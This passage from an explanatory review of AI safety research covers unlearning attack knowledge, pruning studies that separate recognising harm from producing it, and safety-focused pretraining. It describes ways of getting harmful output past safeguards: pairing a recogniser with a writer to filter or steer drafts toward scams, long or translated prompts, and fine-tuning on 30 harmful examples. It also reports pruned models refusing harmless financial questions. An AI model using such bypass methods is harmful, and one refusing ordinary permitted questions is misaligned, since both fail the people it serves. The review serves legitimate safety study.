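Easley and Farquhar compared LIRA with RMU, using the WMDP cybersecurity questions to test forgetting. The numbers below are changes from the original model. "Error" means prediction error on written answers, so a rise in the second column is the intended effect and a rise in the third is damage.

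| Model and method | Attack questions (points) | Error on attack answers | Error on general computing answers | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two methods did about equally well on multiple-choice questions, with RMU slightly ahead on Gemma. LIRA's advantage was in written answers. A rise in error of 5.4 means the model typically gives each correct token about 1/220 of its former probability. RMU had a smaller effect on written answers and often turned the model's output into nonsense, which LIRA avoided.

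Neither method increased the error on general computing, a much better result than any in UNCD-Cyber. RMU also removed far more attack knowledge here than it did for Lang and colleagues, although the two studies used closely related Llama models. The difference probably comes from the data and settings. Easley and Farquhar found the original WMDP training text full of web-page clutter, so they used another model to rewrite it as clean questions and answers. They also tuned each method for the task.

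They also judged that 20 of the 128 WMDP questions they sampled tested harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. A model that guessed on the other 108 and answered all 20 correctly would score (0.25 × 108 + 20) ÷ 128, or about 37 percent. Gemma scored 37 percent after LIRA, down from 58. But the researchers had set the training to stop when the score fell below 38 percent, so the result doesn't show that the model kept those 20 answers in particular.

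The researchers acknowledge that LIRA may only suppress the knowledge, not remove it, and that someone who can train the model further may be able to bring it back. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) found similar limits across the field in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. None of the methods they reviewed produced a model equivalent to one that had never read the unwanted text, and the usual tests mainly show that a model has stopped expressing the knowledge.

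### Did the "benign" tests include defence?

In UNCD-Cyber, the questions the model should still be able to answer cover data structures, computer organisation, networks and operating systems. LIRA's cover general computing, and it uses MMLU to check everything else. Defenders, attackers and game programmers all need this knowledge. Neither test requires the model to find an intruder or decide what to repair first. The closest thing to a test of defence is MMLU's computer-security subject, where scores fell in the original WMDP experiment. Neither of the later papers reports that subject separately.

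Suppose a hospital administrator had asked a model for help in the week Heartbleed was disclosed. She had to compare version numbers to find out which of her servers needed the update, and a model that had kept its general computing knowledge could have helped. She also needed to know what such an attack looks like in network traffic, so that she could check whether someone had already read a server's memory. UNCD-Cyber would count much of that as knowledge to forget. Finally, she needed to know what an attacker could do with the flaw before she could decide whether to replace her private keys, and the advisory didn't explain that.

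LIRA might cause her a further problem, because it trains the model to make questions about attacks hard to distinguish from other computing questions. The researchers' plots show the two kinds overlapping almost completely inside the model. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still tell when a text was medical, which helped one model learn to refuse. A LIRA model might have more trouble noticing that a question or a suspicious file was related to an attack, though Easley and Farquhar didn't test this.

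A direct test would use pairs of questions about the same flaw. One would ask how to exploit it, and the other would ask which systems it affects, how to detect an attack or whether a proposed repair is enough. If unlearning lowered both scores equally, the model would have lost the subject as a whole. If only the exploitation score fell, that would be the first good evidence that unlearning can remove help for attackers while keeping help for defenders. The threat reports that Lang and colleagues dropped because they scored in the middle would be a good source of such pairs.

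## Is recognising harm a separate ability from producing it?

Recognising harm and producing it seem to be partly separate abilities within a single model. When researchers removed a tiny share of the parameters of several chat models, the models gave far fewer harmful answers but could still tell most harmful requests from harmless ones. A good recogniser is still not safe to release, because its owner can use it to pick out harmful drafts written by another program.

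### Turning a recogniser into a writer

The argument that the abilities are inseparable rests on Bayes' rule, a standard formula in probability theory:

p(text | harmful) = p(harmful | text) × p(text) ÷ p(harmful)

The left side is how often a purely harmful writer, such as a scam generator, would produce a given text. On the right, p(harmful | text) is a recogniser's estimate of the probability that the text is harmful, and p(text) is how often an ordinary writer produces it. p(harmful) is the share of the ordinary writer's texts that are harmful. It is the same for every text, so the left side is proportional to p(harmful | text) times p(text).

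Someone could therefore have an ordinary writer produce many drafts without aiming at anything harmful, then keep each one with a probability equal to the recogniser's estimate. If the estimates are accurate, the remaining drafts have the same mixture as a purely harmful writer's output, even though the recogniser wrote none of them.

### 1,100 drafts for one scam

Suppose one draft in 1,000 is a convincing scam, and the recogniser catches 90 percent of these scams. The table shows what the recogniser would flag in a million drafts at two false-positive rates.

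| | 1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Scams flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless drafts flagged | 9,990 | 100 |
| Share of flagged drafts that are scams | 8% | 90% |
| Drafts written for each scam found | about 1,100 | about 1,100 |

With the less accurate recogniser, someone would have to read about twelve flagged drafts to find each scam. A better recogniser would remove nearly all of that reading, but finding each scam would still require writing about 1,111 drafts (1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.9)). At 200 tokens a draft, that is roughly 220,000 tokens, which is a lot for a person to write but little for a language model.

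The recogniser can only select from the drafts the writer produces. If one draft in a billion were harmful, finding one would take about 1.1 billion drafts, and if none were, even a perfect recogniser would find nothing. The argument is therefore much stronger for some harms than for others. An ordinary writer might well produce a scam message, because it consists of ordinary sentences. A working attack on a particular piece of software depends on exact details, and a writer that hasn't learned them will almost never produce them by chance.

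For fraud, one in 1,000 may even be too low. A request for a message in which a grandson asks his grandmother for money is not obviously harmful, because real grandsons send such messages. If one in ten of the model's replies would work as a scam, finding one takes about eleven drafts, and even the less accurate recogniser is correct for about 91 percent of the drafts it flags.

One difficulty with this argument is that the scams that are easiest to recognise tend to be the least convincing. Somebody who keeps only the highest-scoring drafts will collect crude ones that demand gift cards in capital letters, whereas a fraudster wants a scam that the target won't recognise. To find one, the recogniser has to predict whether a message would fool a particular kind of person, which is harder than detecting fraud. A model that can explain to a grandmother why a call sounded so much like her grandson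 has some of that skill.

### Judging while writing

Judging only complete drafts is wasteful. If a scam message has ten sentences, and an ordinary writer has an even chance of making each one suit the scam, only one complete draft in 1,024 will succeed. With a recogniser that judges only finished drafts, the writer would have to produce more than 10,000 sentences on average to get a successful message. If the recogniser could reliably judge each sentence as it appeared, and the writer rewrote each rejected sentence before continuing, the average would be about 20.

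*Classifier-guided generation* applies this idea to every word. The program multiplies the writer's probability for each possible next word by the classifier's estimate of the probability that a text continuing with that word will have the wanted property. Suppose a message so far reads "Grandma, could you buy me some", and the writer gives "milk" a probability of 60 percent, "flowers" 38 percent and "gift cards" 2 percent. If the classifier estimates that half of the messages continuing with "gift cards" will be scams, but only one in 1,000 of the others, the probability of "gift cards" rises from 2 to 91 percent.

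Researchers developed such methods for harmless purposes. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), Dathathri and colleagues used small classifiers to steer GPT-2 towards a chosen topic or sentiment without retraining it. They also used a toxicity classifier to steer it away from toxic language. Yang and Klein's *FUDGE* (2021) trained a classifier on unfinished text to predict whether the finished text would have a property such as a formal tone. The mathematics is the same whether or not the property is desirable, so the toxicity classifier would steer a model towards toxic language just as well as away from it.

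A recogniser that explains its verdicts can help even more, because the writer learns what to change as well as whether the draft failed. For example, the recogniser might comment that no real grandson would give his surname. But judging unfinished text is harder than judging a complete message. "Grandma, it's me" opens both scams and birthday calls, and the sentence that reveals the scam may come near the end. In the ten-sentence example, a recogniser that couldn't judge anything before the eighth sentence would need about 2,050 sentences, roughly 100 times as many as one that could judge from the start.

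So recognition and production are hard to keep apart in a *system* whose owner can combine several programs. A developer who trains a model to recognise scams but not write them can't prevent someone from pairing it with another program that writes fluently. Whether the two abilities can exist separately inside one model is still an open empirical question.

### Writing without understanding

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that an AI model that writes well isn't necessarily as good at judging writing, even though people usually learn to understand something before they can produce it well. The paper tested language and image models in controlled experiments, in which the models had to generate something, choose the right answer from several options, or answer questions about what they had generated. It found that models' ability to generate impressive work didn't depend on equally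 good understanding, though the results varied with the task and the type of model.

The models in those experiments are now old, and the gap found in 2023 may have closed since. The gap was also the opposite of what a developer worried about fraud would want, which is a model that understands scams but writes them badly. Still, the finding shows that how well a model writes doesn't determine how well it can judge.

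### Finding the parameters behind a harmful answer

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can lose the ability to produce harmful content but still recognise it. They compare their approach to studies of patients with brain injuries. If an injury takes away someone's speech but leaves their comprehension, the two can't depend on exactly the same tissue. The researchers set selected parameters to zero in three chat models, which is called pruning, and then checked which abilities survived. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion.

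To find the parameters, they disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. They then calculated a score for each parameter W:

score = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the model's prediction error on a harmful answer, on the same logarithmic scale as in pretraining. The second factor is the slope, which is how fast the error changes as W increases. Setting W to zero changes the error by roughly minus the score. If W is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the parameter should raise the error by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10 percent less likely. A negative score therefore marks a parameter that helps the model give harmful answers. This is only an estimate, because the slope can change as W goes to zero and because removing many parameters at once can have effects that their separate scores don't predict.

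A parameter that helps with harmful answers may also help with everything else, since any answer needs grammar. The researchers therefore scored the parameters again on 412 harmless requests and their answers. This time they ignored the sign of the scores, to protect any parameter with a large influence. They then pruned the parameters that ranked near the top for harmful answers but not for harmless ones.

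The pruned parameters made up between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of each model, or 40,000 to 80,000 parameters in a model with 8 billion. When the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen parameters of similar size from the same parts of the models, almost nothing changed. Removing the next-ranked parameters had some effect, but less than removing the top ones.

### How far harmful answers fell

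The test requests came from a different collection and covered malware, physical harm, hate speech, privacy violations and adult content. An automatic scorer rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it was. The unpruned models would have refused many of these requests, so the researchers tried eight methods of getting past refusals. The table shows average scores before and after pruning for three of these methods. The long-prompt test used another collection of requests.

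| Way of getting past refusals | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with added instructions | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Very long prompts | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Further training on harmless text | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

The drops are mostly large but uneven. The pruned Llama model still scored fairly high on long prompts, and at one of the shorter prompt lengths it scored slightly higher than the original.

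The hardest test combined two methods, one of which disabled the model's refusals. Pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35, so about half of its harmful ability remained. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Under the same combination, the reductions were 92 to 97 percent on requests from the collection that the researchers had used to choose the parameters, if they accepted a loss of up to ten percentage points in trivia accuracy. Llama's result comes from a new collection, so it better indicates how pruning would work on requests that nobody had prepared for.

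A pruned model typically went back to refusing if its refusals still worked, but often produced repetitive or incoherent text when they were disabled. The second result is important evidence that pruning did more than make the models more likely to refuse. The models kept most of their general abilities. Trivia accuracy fell from 68 to 64 percent in Llama and from 69 to 65 percent in the smaller Qwen model, while instruction following declined the most.

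The researchers also chose parameters using only one type of harm at a time. Pruning those identified from malware requests also substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, though the three subjects have little in common. The models therefore seem to have lost something closer to a general ability to use what they knew to answer harmful requests, rather than knowledge about malware.

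### Could the pruned models still recognise harm?

Orgad and colleagues tested recognition by asking the models whether a request was harmful, and explanation by asking them to analyse why. Another model graded the explanations from 1 to 5. For the first three rows below, they bypassed the models' refusals so they could see what ability remained. The last two rows show how often the models refused when asked normally.

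| | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refused to say whether harmful | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |
| Refused to explain | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

Both abilities survived much better than harmful answering did, which is good evidence that they don't all depend on the same parameters. The researchers call them largely intact, but that is generous. They combined the first two rows into one score by averaging the share of harmful requests that the model called harmful and the share of harmless requests that it called harmless. Llama's score fell from 98.5 to 84 percent, but this average hides a larger decline on harmless requests. Llama wrongly called almost a third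 of them harmful, up from one in 50. The researchers had generated these requests as harmless counterparts to the harmful ones, so they resemble the near-copies that gave Tuzhykov's commercial detector the most trouble, and protective writing contains a lot of such text.

The refusals are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the model. Before pruning, the Qwen model nearly always explained why a request was dangerous. Afterwards it nearly always refused, and gave the explanation only when the researchers forced it to. Someone who wanted to understand a suspicious message would get no help, even though the model could still explain the danger.

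The test was also easier than recognising a scam, because a request for malware states its purpose while a scam message hides it. The model only had to know that malware is bad. None of these results shows whether a pruned model could tell that the polite "lawyer" who rang Jay Mattier was lying.

### Removing the other abilities

If recognition and production are separate, it should also be possible to damage recognition without damaging production. Orgad and colleagues found that removing certain parameters from the smaller Qwen model made it answer "no" whenever they asked whether a request was harmful, though it still wrote coherently and explained harm well. They couldn't do the same in Llama, where recognition, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together as they removed more parameters. This suggests that Llama's recognition of harm depends on the same parameters as its general understanding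 of language.

After refusals were removed, one version of the Qwen model could still write harmful answers fluently, but its explanations of harm became nonsense. Its explanation of why a request to pirate and distribute software was harmful was that the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates. For another request, the explanation was supposed spelling mistakes. A developer would want the reverse, and the result resembles the gap that *The Generative AI Paradox* described.

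The sets of parameters for the four abilities (answering, refusing, recognising and explaining) barely overlapped. Any two sets shared less than 3.3 percent of their combined parameters. Yet pruning one ability sometimes damaged another, as the pirate example shows, so a small overlap doesn't guarantee that two abilities are independent. The parameters for refusal were concentrated in far fewer layers than those for harmful answers. Removing the refusal parameters from five to seven neighbouring layers had as much effect as removing them from the whole model. For harmful answers, the researchers had to remove the parameters from half of Llama's layers to get the full effect, and half wasn't enough in the Qwen models.

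Orgad and colleagues also examined emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Pruning a different small set of parameters before the training reduced this spread, although the model still learned to give the bad advice. Pruning the parameters for harmful answers helped only occasionally. This fits the distinction between ability and inclination, since a model can lose much of its ability to answer harmful requests and still become inclined to misbehave.

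### Separation appears mainly after alignment training

The two abilities were less separate in models that had only been pretrained. The clearest evidence comes from OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published versions from several stages of its training. For each version, Orgad and colleagues measured how far they could reduce harmful answers without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten percentage points. They used the same method of getting past refusals on every version, and repeated the test on the chat versions with refusals also disabled.

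| Stage of training | Reduction in harmful answers | Reduction with refusals also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 47% | – |
| After training on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 98% | 94% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

Training on example answers made the model easier to prune, but mostly because pruning strengthened its refusals. The deeper separation appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers. With refusals disabled, an instruction-trained Mistral model without explicit safety training showed only a 40 percent reduction, so learning to follow instructions isn't enough to cause the separation. But the later OLMo versions had also had more training, and the researchers acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could show what drives the change.

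Separating harmful answers from general ability also depended on model size. The researchers couldn't do it at all in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They could in one with 7 billion, but with a considerable trade-off, and it worked best in the two larger models.

These experiments cast doubt on the idea that choosing a model's pretraining text can make it able to recognise harm but not produce it, because the two abilities separated mainly after developers had taught the model which answers to prefer. The researchers didn't compare models pretrained on filtered and unfiltered text, so they can't say whether filtering would help or hinder that separation. A model pretrained without examples of harm might be less able to produce it to begin with, or it might have a poorer basis for learning what to refuse.

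### Facts did not separate

To check that their method couldn't selectively remove just any ability, Orgad and colleagues tried it on factual knowledge, pruning the parameters that contributed most to answering trivia questions. Harmful answers declined roughly in step with trivia accuracy, so the researchers found no way to remove the facts without affecting the rest of the model. In the unlearning experiments by Lang and colleagues, scores on attack questions and on ordinary computer science also rose and fell together.

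Trivia covers almost everything, so a narrow set of dangerous facts might be easier to isolate. Still, the pruned models seem to have kept most of what they knew and lost much of their ability to use it for a harmful answer. That is close to what a developer should want for fraud, because warnings draw on the same facts, but it would be much less reassuring for knowledge that is dangerous in itself.

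### Harmless questions about money

Pruning also changed how models responded to harmless questions on subjects they often refuse. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless requests for financial advice, a subject they chose because models learn to refuse requests such as help with insider trading. The share that Llama refused rose from 2 to 70 percent. The share of answers that the smaller Qwen model began with an apology rose from 0 to 73 percent, but it usually went on to answer the question.

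Ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning would have missed this. It is a serious fault in a model meant to protect people from fraud, because asking whether an investment offer is genuine sounds rather like the questions models refuse. A model that won't discuss the offer gives the person less help than Burke and colleagues' three-minute lesson on investment fraud, which at least told people to look up the seller.

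### Thirty examples to bring it back

When Orgad and colleagues trained their pruned models on just 30 harmful requests and answers, the models regained much of their ability to produce harmful answers. Such a fast recovery would be very unlikely if pruning had erased the underlying knowledge, so the result supports their claim that pruning disrupted production and left the knowledge in place. It also means pruning would offer little protection for a model whose parameters are public.

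The recovery was incomplete, and the automatic scorer tended to miss this. Asked for a tool that writes fake reviews, the original model, after the same extra training, responded with a list of features, while the pruned one gave the tool a name and a one-sentence description. The scorer still rated them 0.95 and 0.81. The researchers also had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions. The median for the original models was 9, and the pruned models received more low scores. Some of the recovered answers had the headings and vocabulary of a harmful answer but little substance. But 30 examples is very little training, and someone who used more might recover more.

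Orgad and colleagues describe their results as insight into how models work, not as a defence that developers could already deploy.

### Knowing that a request is harmful and answering it anyway

Other researchers have left the parameters for harmful answers alone and looked at whether a model's internal activity still registers harm when the model complies. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activity at the last word of the user's request with its activity slightly later, after the markers that chat software adds to show that the request is over.

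The researchers calculated each model's average activity for harmful requests it refused and for harmless requests it answered, both at the end of the request and after the closing markers that follow it. They then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. When a model wrongly answered a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request was closer to the average for harmful requests, but after the closing markers it was closer to the average for answered requests. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the models' activity reflected whether a request was harmful before it reflected whether they would refuse it. Removing the closing markers also cut one Llama 3 model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96 to 59 percent.

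That comparison shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the activity directly. They took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm, to which the correct answer is no. The model tended to answer yes when they pushed the activity in the direction associated with harmfulness, but still tended to answer no when they pushed it in the direction associated with refusal. If the two directions had represented the same thing, both pushes should have had the same effect.

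In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models that can write code on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with 97 to 98 percent of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. The researchers fitted linear probes, the kind of simple classifier that Li and colleagues had used on models trained with toxic text, to see whether the models' activity still distinguished 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones.

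After the harmful training, the probes in the later layers could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, was above 0.97. Guessing would give 0.5. The scores were almost the same as before the training, so the models had kept the information that separates the two kinds of request but no longer acted on it.

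This is weaker evidence of recognition than it sounds, because a model has to represent what a request is asking for in order to carry it out. A model that complied so readily was bound to retain information about the request's content. A probe can use that information even if the model never treats it as a reason to refuse. Some of the difference may also come from the vocabulary of the requests, and a classifier trained only on their words would show how much.

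Tian and colleagues also fitted new probes after the harmful training, so their results can't show that the models still represented harm in the same way. A separate measurement suggests they didn't. Across five models, the internal direction that distinguished harmful from harmless requests turned by an average of 54 degrees. At that angle, a detector fitted to the original direction would register only about 59 percent of a shift along the new one. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, report that harmful training had little effect on the internal judgement of harm in the models they studied. Both teams may be right, since they used different models and measurements. But a developer relying on such a detector would need to check it again after every round of training.

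A model may start to refuse a request and still comply. Tian and colleagues trained one of the models on another harmful dataset and selected 32 requests for which it had at least a 90 percent probability of opening with a refusal. For 22 of them, it refused at first and then gave harmful content.

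## What can developers do instead of deleting?

Developers can keep text about harm and change what a model learns from it. They can rewrite the text as an explanation, label it, or confine its effects to parameters that they later remove. In one experiment on web pages, rewriting made a small model less likely to carry out harmful requests, while training only on the safest pages made it more likely to. In a simpler, artificial setting, rewriting did worse than deletion. All three methods require developers to sort the text first, and there is little evidence that the methods preserve the detail that makes a warning useful.

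### A safety score from 0 to 5

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined rewriting and labelling in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They first scored web pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection that Rathi and Radford also used.

| Score | What the page may contain |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children, and no references to illegal activity |
| 1 | Mild swearing, or passing mentions of alcohol or romance |
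| 2 | Minor insults, or mild financial, legal or medical advice without a disclaimer |
| 3 | Stereotypes, suggestive themes, or brief mentions of crime, weapons or self-harm |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, or detailed references to illegal activity |
| 5 | Threats, hate speech, or instructions for illegal or harmful acts |

The scoring model is instructed to consider context, but none of the levels covers warnings. The FTC's guide to family-emergency scams would probably get at least a 3 because it describes a crime, and might get a 4 because it explains how the scammers work. Mendu and colleagues' "topical" label would have separated such a page from the scams themselves.

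Two models scored each page, and the researchers used the higher score. This catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. Some of the models they tried during development made obvious mistakes. One gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

### Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons

The researchers then used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite the pages that had scored from 1 to 3. They instructed it to write material suitable for middle-school students, such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. They also told it to keep all the ideas, explain why any sensitive one was sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. The rewrites came to about 100 billion tokens.

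One original page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about an old picture of people hanging from trees. The parent explains that these were lynchings, that racism often motivated them, and that everyone deserves kindness.

The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which one person asks for something harmful and the other declines, politely explains why, and may suggest an alternative. They also had the model turn these conversations into articles on the ethical principle involved. They call these articles moral education.

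The researchers trained a series of models, adding one kind of text at a time. They then trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and afterwards all the models refused almost every harmful request. But refusals learned this late are fragile, and even harmless training can weaken or remove them, so the researchers trained the models a little more on school mathematics problems.

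| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the mathematics | Average of nine general tests |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Those pages, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% or 23.0% | 42.9% |

The paper's text gives 20.0 percent for the last model, while the bar chart in its first version gives 23.0. Maini and colleagues also write that moral education brought the largest gain, but in their results it lowered the rate by at most 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten pages.

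The paper's main result, a fall from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, comes from adding a warning label to harmful text and using that label to steer the model's answers. Maini and colleagues give the same figures in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

### Does a rewritten page still protect anyone?

The paper prints only the opening of the conversation about the postcard. That opening leaves out the town, the year and the fact that people bought such pictures as souvenirs, which may best help a reader understand how openly people accepted the killings. The parent might mention the souvenirs later, but the researchers found that their own early attempts often skipped important details. They rewrote the instructions until the results improved, but they don't report how much detail survived in the final collection.

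The rule that every sentence must be safe out of context particularly affects fraud warnings. On its own, "You must act now" is a scammer's line. A careful rewriter could change it to "Dishonest callers often say that you have to act immediately", which keeps the warning sign and loses little. The news report about Jay Mattier would be harder to rewrite because its value lies in how the whole conversation unfolded. A security advisory also needs its exact version numbers, which would be out of place in a lesson for 12-year-olds.

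The refusals and moral lessons probably preserve even less. If a page explaining a fraud scored 4, the model would learn from a conversation where somebody refuses to help with fraud, and then perhaps from an article about honesty. Neither would contain the warning signs a grandmother should listen for. The last two steps could therefore lower the attack success rate without adding any protective knowledge.

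The general tests wouldn't reveal this, because they cover subjects such as science and common sense. Maini and colleagues did test their model on 300 harmless requests about controversial subjects and found it no less helpful than the standard one, although they mention a modest rise in unnecessary refusals in their introduction. A better test for protective writing would be to have the models judge suspicious messages and explain what to do about them.

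Rewriting a page requires separating the facts readers need from those that would only help an attacker. When the same fact helps both, the rewriter can soften the tone but can't keep the fact for readers while withholding it from attackers.

### What the comparison can't separate

Maini and colleagues conclude that the model trained on the safest pages did worst because its training data contained no unsafe text, so it hadn't learned how to respond to it. The missing warnings might explain the result instead, because a filter that removes every page mentioning crime removes the FTC's guide as well as the scammer's script. This experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing the loss of protective writing, but it removed protective and harmful writing together, so it can't separate their effects.

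The rewritten pages came before the refusals in the series, so the refusals can't explain the 10.2-point improvement from the rewrites. But the rewritten pages both expose the model to a subject and repeatedly explain why certain acts are wrong. To separate these two effects, the researchers would have needed neutral rewrites that kept the facts and left out the disapproval. They would also have needed a model trained on only the safest pages and the refusals to tell whether the refusals would have worked just as well without the rewrites.

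The refusals also resemble the test requests. The instructions for writing them list eight kinds of harmful request, from malware to invasions of privacy, and all eight are categories in JailbreakBench, one of the four collections of test requests. Training a model on refusals in these categories should help it refuse similar requests. That's a legitimate way to make a model safer, but the resulting improvement is weak evidence that the model understands harm better. Tice and colleagues' documents about AI systems choosing well have a similar limitation, because they match the kind of choice in the test.

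A follow-up by part of the same team, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, supports the finding about safe text. The researchers trained models on 600 billion tokens. They added the rewritten pages, refusals and labels from the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or not at all. With ordinary text generation, the model trained without them was the least safe after pretraining. It also answered 6.0 percent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7 percent for the model that had them from the start.

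Models generally gave the safest answers when the added text began after 20 or 60 percent of training, perhaps because they had learned ordinary language first. Models that started earlier saw more of the added text in total, so the amount and the timing varied together. But seeing more of it didn't consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

### Warnings that can be reversed

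In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) controlled exactly what a model read by building a small artificial world, with texts about invented relations between drugs and their effects. "Drug B leads to heart failure" is a warning about a side effect. "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" states the same fact, but the researchers treat it as harmful because someone who wants to cause heart failure could use it to find a drug.

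They trained models with 135 million parameters from scratch, then taught them to refuse harmful requests. To get past the refusals, they either wrote the first words of the model's answer or trained the model further on harmless text.

| What the researchers did to the pretraining text | Harmful answers, opening supplied | Harmful answers, after harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the harmful direction, kept the warnings | 30.6% | 43.2% |
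| Rewrote the harmful direction as a danger | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed the harmful direction and the warnings | near 0% | near 0% |
| Removed the harmful direction, added safety labels | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The first row is direct evidence that a model can learn an attack from warnings alone. This model had read that drug B causes heart failure, but it had not read any text that started from heart failure and named a drug. It had also seen harmless relations stated in both directions, which presumably taught it how to reverse a relation. Removing the warnings almost completely stopped the model from learning the attack, but it also cut the model's accuracy on safe questions from 73.5 to 53.9 percent.

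Rewriting did worse than deletion here, probably because the rewritten texts still connected the drug to its effect. That doesn't necessarily conflict with *Safety Pretraining*, which measured whether a model complied with harmful requests. Compliance depends heavily on the model's inclination, whereas a harmful answer in the artificial world requires a specific fact, which the model can still learn from a rewrite that keeps it.

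Real warnings are rarely this easy to reverse. A poisoner needs only the drug's name from "drug B leads to heart failure", but a scammer who reads that callers clone voices still has to find a program, a recording and a telephone number. The experiment therefore resembles warnings about poisons and dangerous chemicals more closely than warnings about fraud, and it used tiny models.

### Labels instead of deletion

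Korbak and colleagues tested an earlier form of the labels in the last row, called *conditional pretraining*, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They used models with roughly 100 million parameters. They scored each training sentence for a fault such as toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. After training, they started every new text with the "good" marker. Of the five methods they compared, this best balanced avoiding bad text with keeping general ability.

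Conditional pretraining works because the model learns two styles of writing and which marker introduces each:

p(text) = p(good) × p(text | good) + p(bad) × p(text | bad)

Developers can keep the bad text and use a classifier to mark each training document or sentence as "good" or "bad". An ordinary model writes a mixture of both kinds, but a developer can ask a model trained with these markers for only good text by always supplying the "good" marker. The model still learns from the bad text and can use that knowledge to recognise it, but anyone who can supply the "bad" marker can also ask the model to write it. Labelling tries to separate what the model knows from what it normally writes, but it still relies on the classifier to separate good documents, or at least sentences, from bad ones.

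Warning notices had little effect in experiments by Enkhbayar and by Slocum and colleagues. Conditional pretraining seems to work better because the developer uses the training label again when the model generates text. If a model has learned to put a warning next to bad code, as Enkhbayar's did, a program can check for the warning and choose a different output.

During pretraining, Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random places in text flagged as potentially unsafe, so that it made up about 5 percent of each sequence. When the finished model writes, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and checks how likely the model is to produce the marker after each one. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and picks the most fluent of the rest.

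Introducing the marker only after pretraining worked much less well. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 30 percent of the time against the model that learned the marker late, and about 8 percent against the model that learned it during pretraining. In the follow-up study, linear probes also separated harmful text from safe text most cleanly in models that had seen the marker from the start. Labelling may therefore help a model recognise harm, whereas heavy filtering made recognition worse in Longpre and colleagues' experiments.

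SafeBeam is a form of the classifier-guided generation described in the previous section, in which the model acts as its own classifier. It has the same weakness, since someone who controls the program could keep the half that SafeBeam discards. It could also make protective answers vaguer. If the marker has come to signal any description of a crime, SafeBeam will tend to discard sentences that explain how a scam works and keep warnings to be careful.

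### A judgment every hundred words

Li, Tang and colleagues split each training document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier adds a safety label after each one. An unsafe label also includes the type of harm and comes with a signal to stop writing. A model trained on this text learns to label what it has just written and to stop if the label is unsafe.

The method worked well in the artificial world, where it kept accuracy on safe questions at 75.0 percent. The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real web pages. It classified text as safe or unsafe better than a model with only ordinary safety training, and it resisted attacks better than both that model and the one Maini and colleagues had released. The team assumed that attackers could send prompts or training examples to a company's model but couldn't get its parameters.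 An attacker who had the parameters could make the program ignore the verdicts.

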